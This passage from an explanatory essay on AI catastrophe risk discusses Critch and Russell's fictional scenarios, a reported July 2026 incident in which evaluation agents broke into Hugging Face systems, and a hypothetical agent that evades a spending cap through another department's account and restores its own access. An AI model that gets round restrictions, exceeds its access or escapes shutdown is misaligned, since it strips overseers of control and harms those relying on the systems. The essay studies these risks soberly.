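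Critch and Russell tell two invented stories to show how such harm could last. In one, employers use a free program that predicts who will be arrested. People it marks as risky can't find work, and some of them steal to live. The police use the program too, so they arrest more of the unemployed, and the arrests seem to confirm the predictions. The program only answers questions, but the cycle continues, and no company or police force can end it alone.

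In the other story, software takes over management because automated companies are faster and cheaper, and firms that keep human managers go out of business. Mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies supply one another and eventually need nothing from people. Their activity slowly uses up farmland and drinking water. By the time people agree that this is harmful, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that live on acacia trees and lose the ability to digest anything else.

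The second story is a poor example of catastrophe without goals, because its companies pursue profit, size, market share and status, goals they learned from human managers. It is also fiction, and some of its steps are much better supported than others. Competition pushes firms to remove human checks, as Danielsson and Uthemann argued for finance. Organizations lose skills and staff once automation works, as NERL's lack of trained data-entry staff showed. But no industry has come close to running without outside supplies, and when automated systems failed in the cases above, people could restore them or do without them.

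The dependence in the story could lead to catastrophe without a fast failure. People might have years to correct the problem but be unable to agree that it exists, so extra hours of slack would help very little. Critch and Russell propose an institution that would monitor how algorithms interact around the world and judge whether people could still shut them down or redirect them.

### Systems that work around restrictions

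In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI and outside investigators. Unlike the earlier failures, this one involved an obstacle to correction that can adapt. A relay with the wrong setting keeps making the same mistake until an engineer resets it, but an agent that finds one route blocked may look for another. It doesn't need a persistent goal to do this, since a task and a restriction that stands in its way can be enough.

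At the invented retailer, a daily cap stopped the faulty ordering system. Suppose instead that an agent tasked with keeping the shelves full reached the cap and placed the remaining orders through another department's account. The cap would no longer limit the loss, and the staff's earlier calculation of how long they could safely take to respond would be wrong. If the agent could also restore its own access, staff might have to repeat the repair.

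An agent like this might still stop when its task ended, and the July attack is not evidence that such a failure would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a case of misalignment, in which the AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and would defend against it mainly by strengthening the systems an attacker might reach. The attack makes that defence look more useful. But it happened during a test, when they expect people to discover bad behaviour before it can do serious harm.

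### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor say that fast adoption of AI should worry them, but by 2025 they had seen none for consequential tasks. If grid companies and hospitals let AI act alone within a year or two, before regulators could respond, they would lose a main reason for their confidence. Other events would also count against the sceptics. An AI failure in one sector might badly delay recovery in another, or a service might stay shut for weeks after engineers had found the fault, because nobody could run it by hand. In a military exercise, automated forces on both sides might escalate before their commanders could intervene.

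People who fear a catastrophe should worry less if services recovered from severe tests. A country could cut power, phones and payments together in one region and see whether staff restored them before batteries and fuel ran out. It would also be reassuring if simple limits repeatedly contained faults in AI systems that trade or order goods. A long period without accidents would be weaker evidence, because it can happen even when the risk is substantial, as the record of nuclear weapons shows.

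Both sides need records of the errors that checks caught as well as the errors that got through. Hart and Goldwater could count thousands of missile conferences because the military had logged them. But before June 1980 the military had not logged false messages from faulty computers or communications equipment, and NORAD could only estimate that these occurred two or three times a year.
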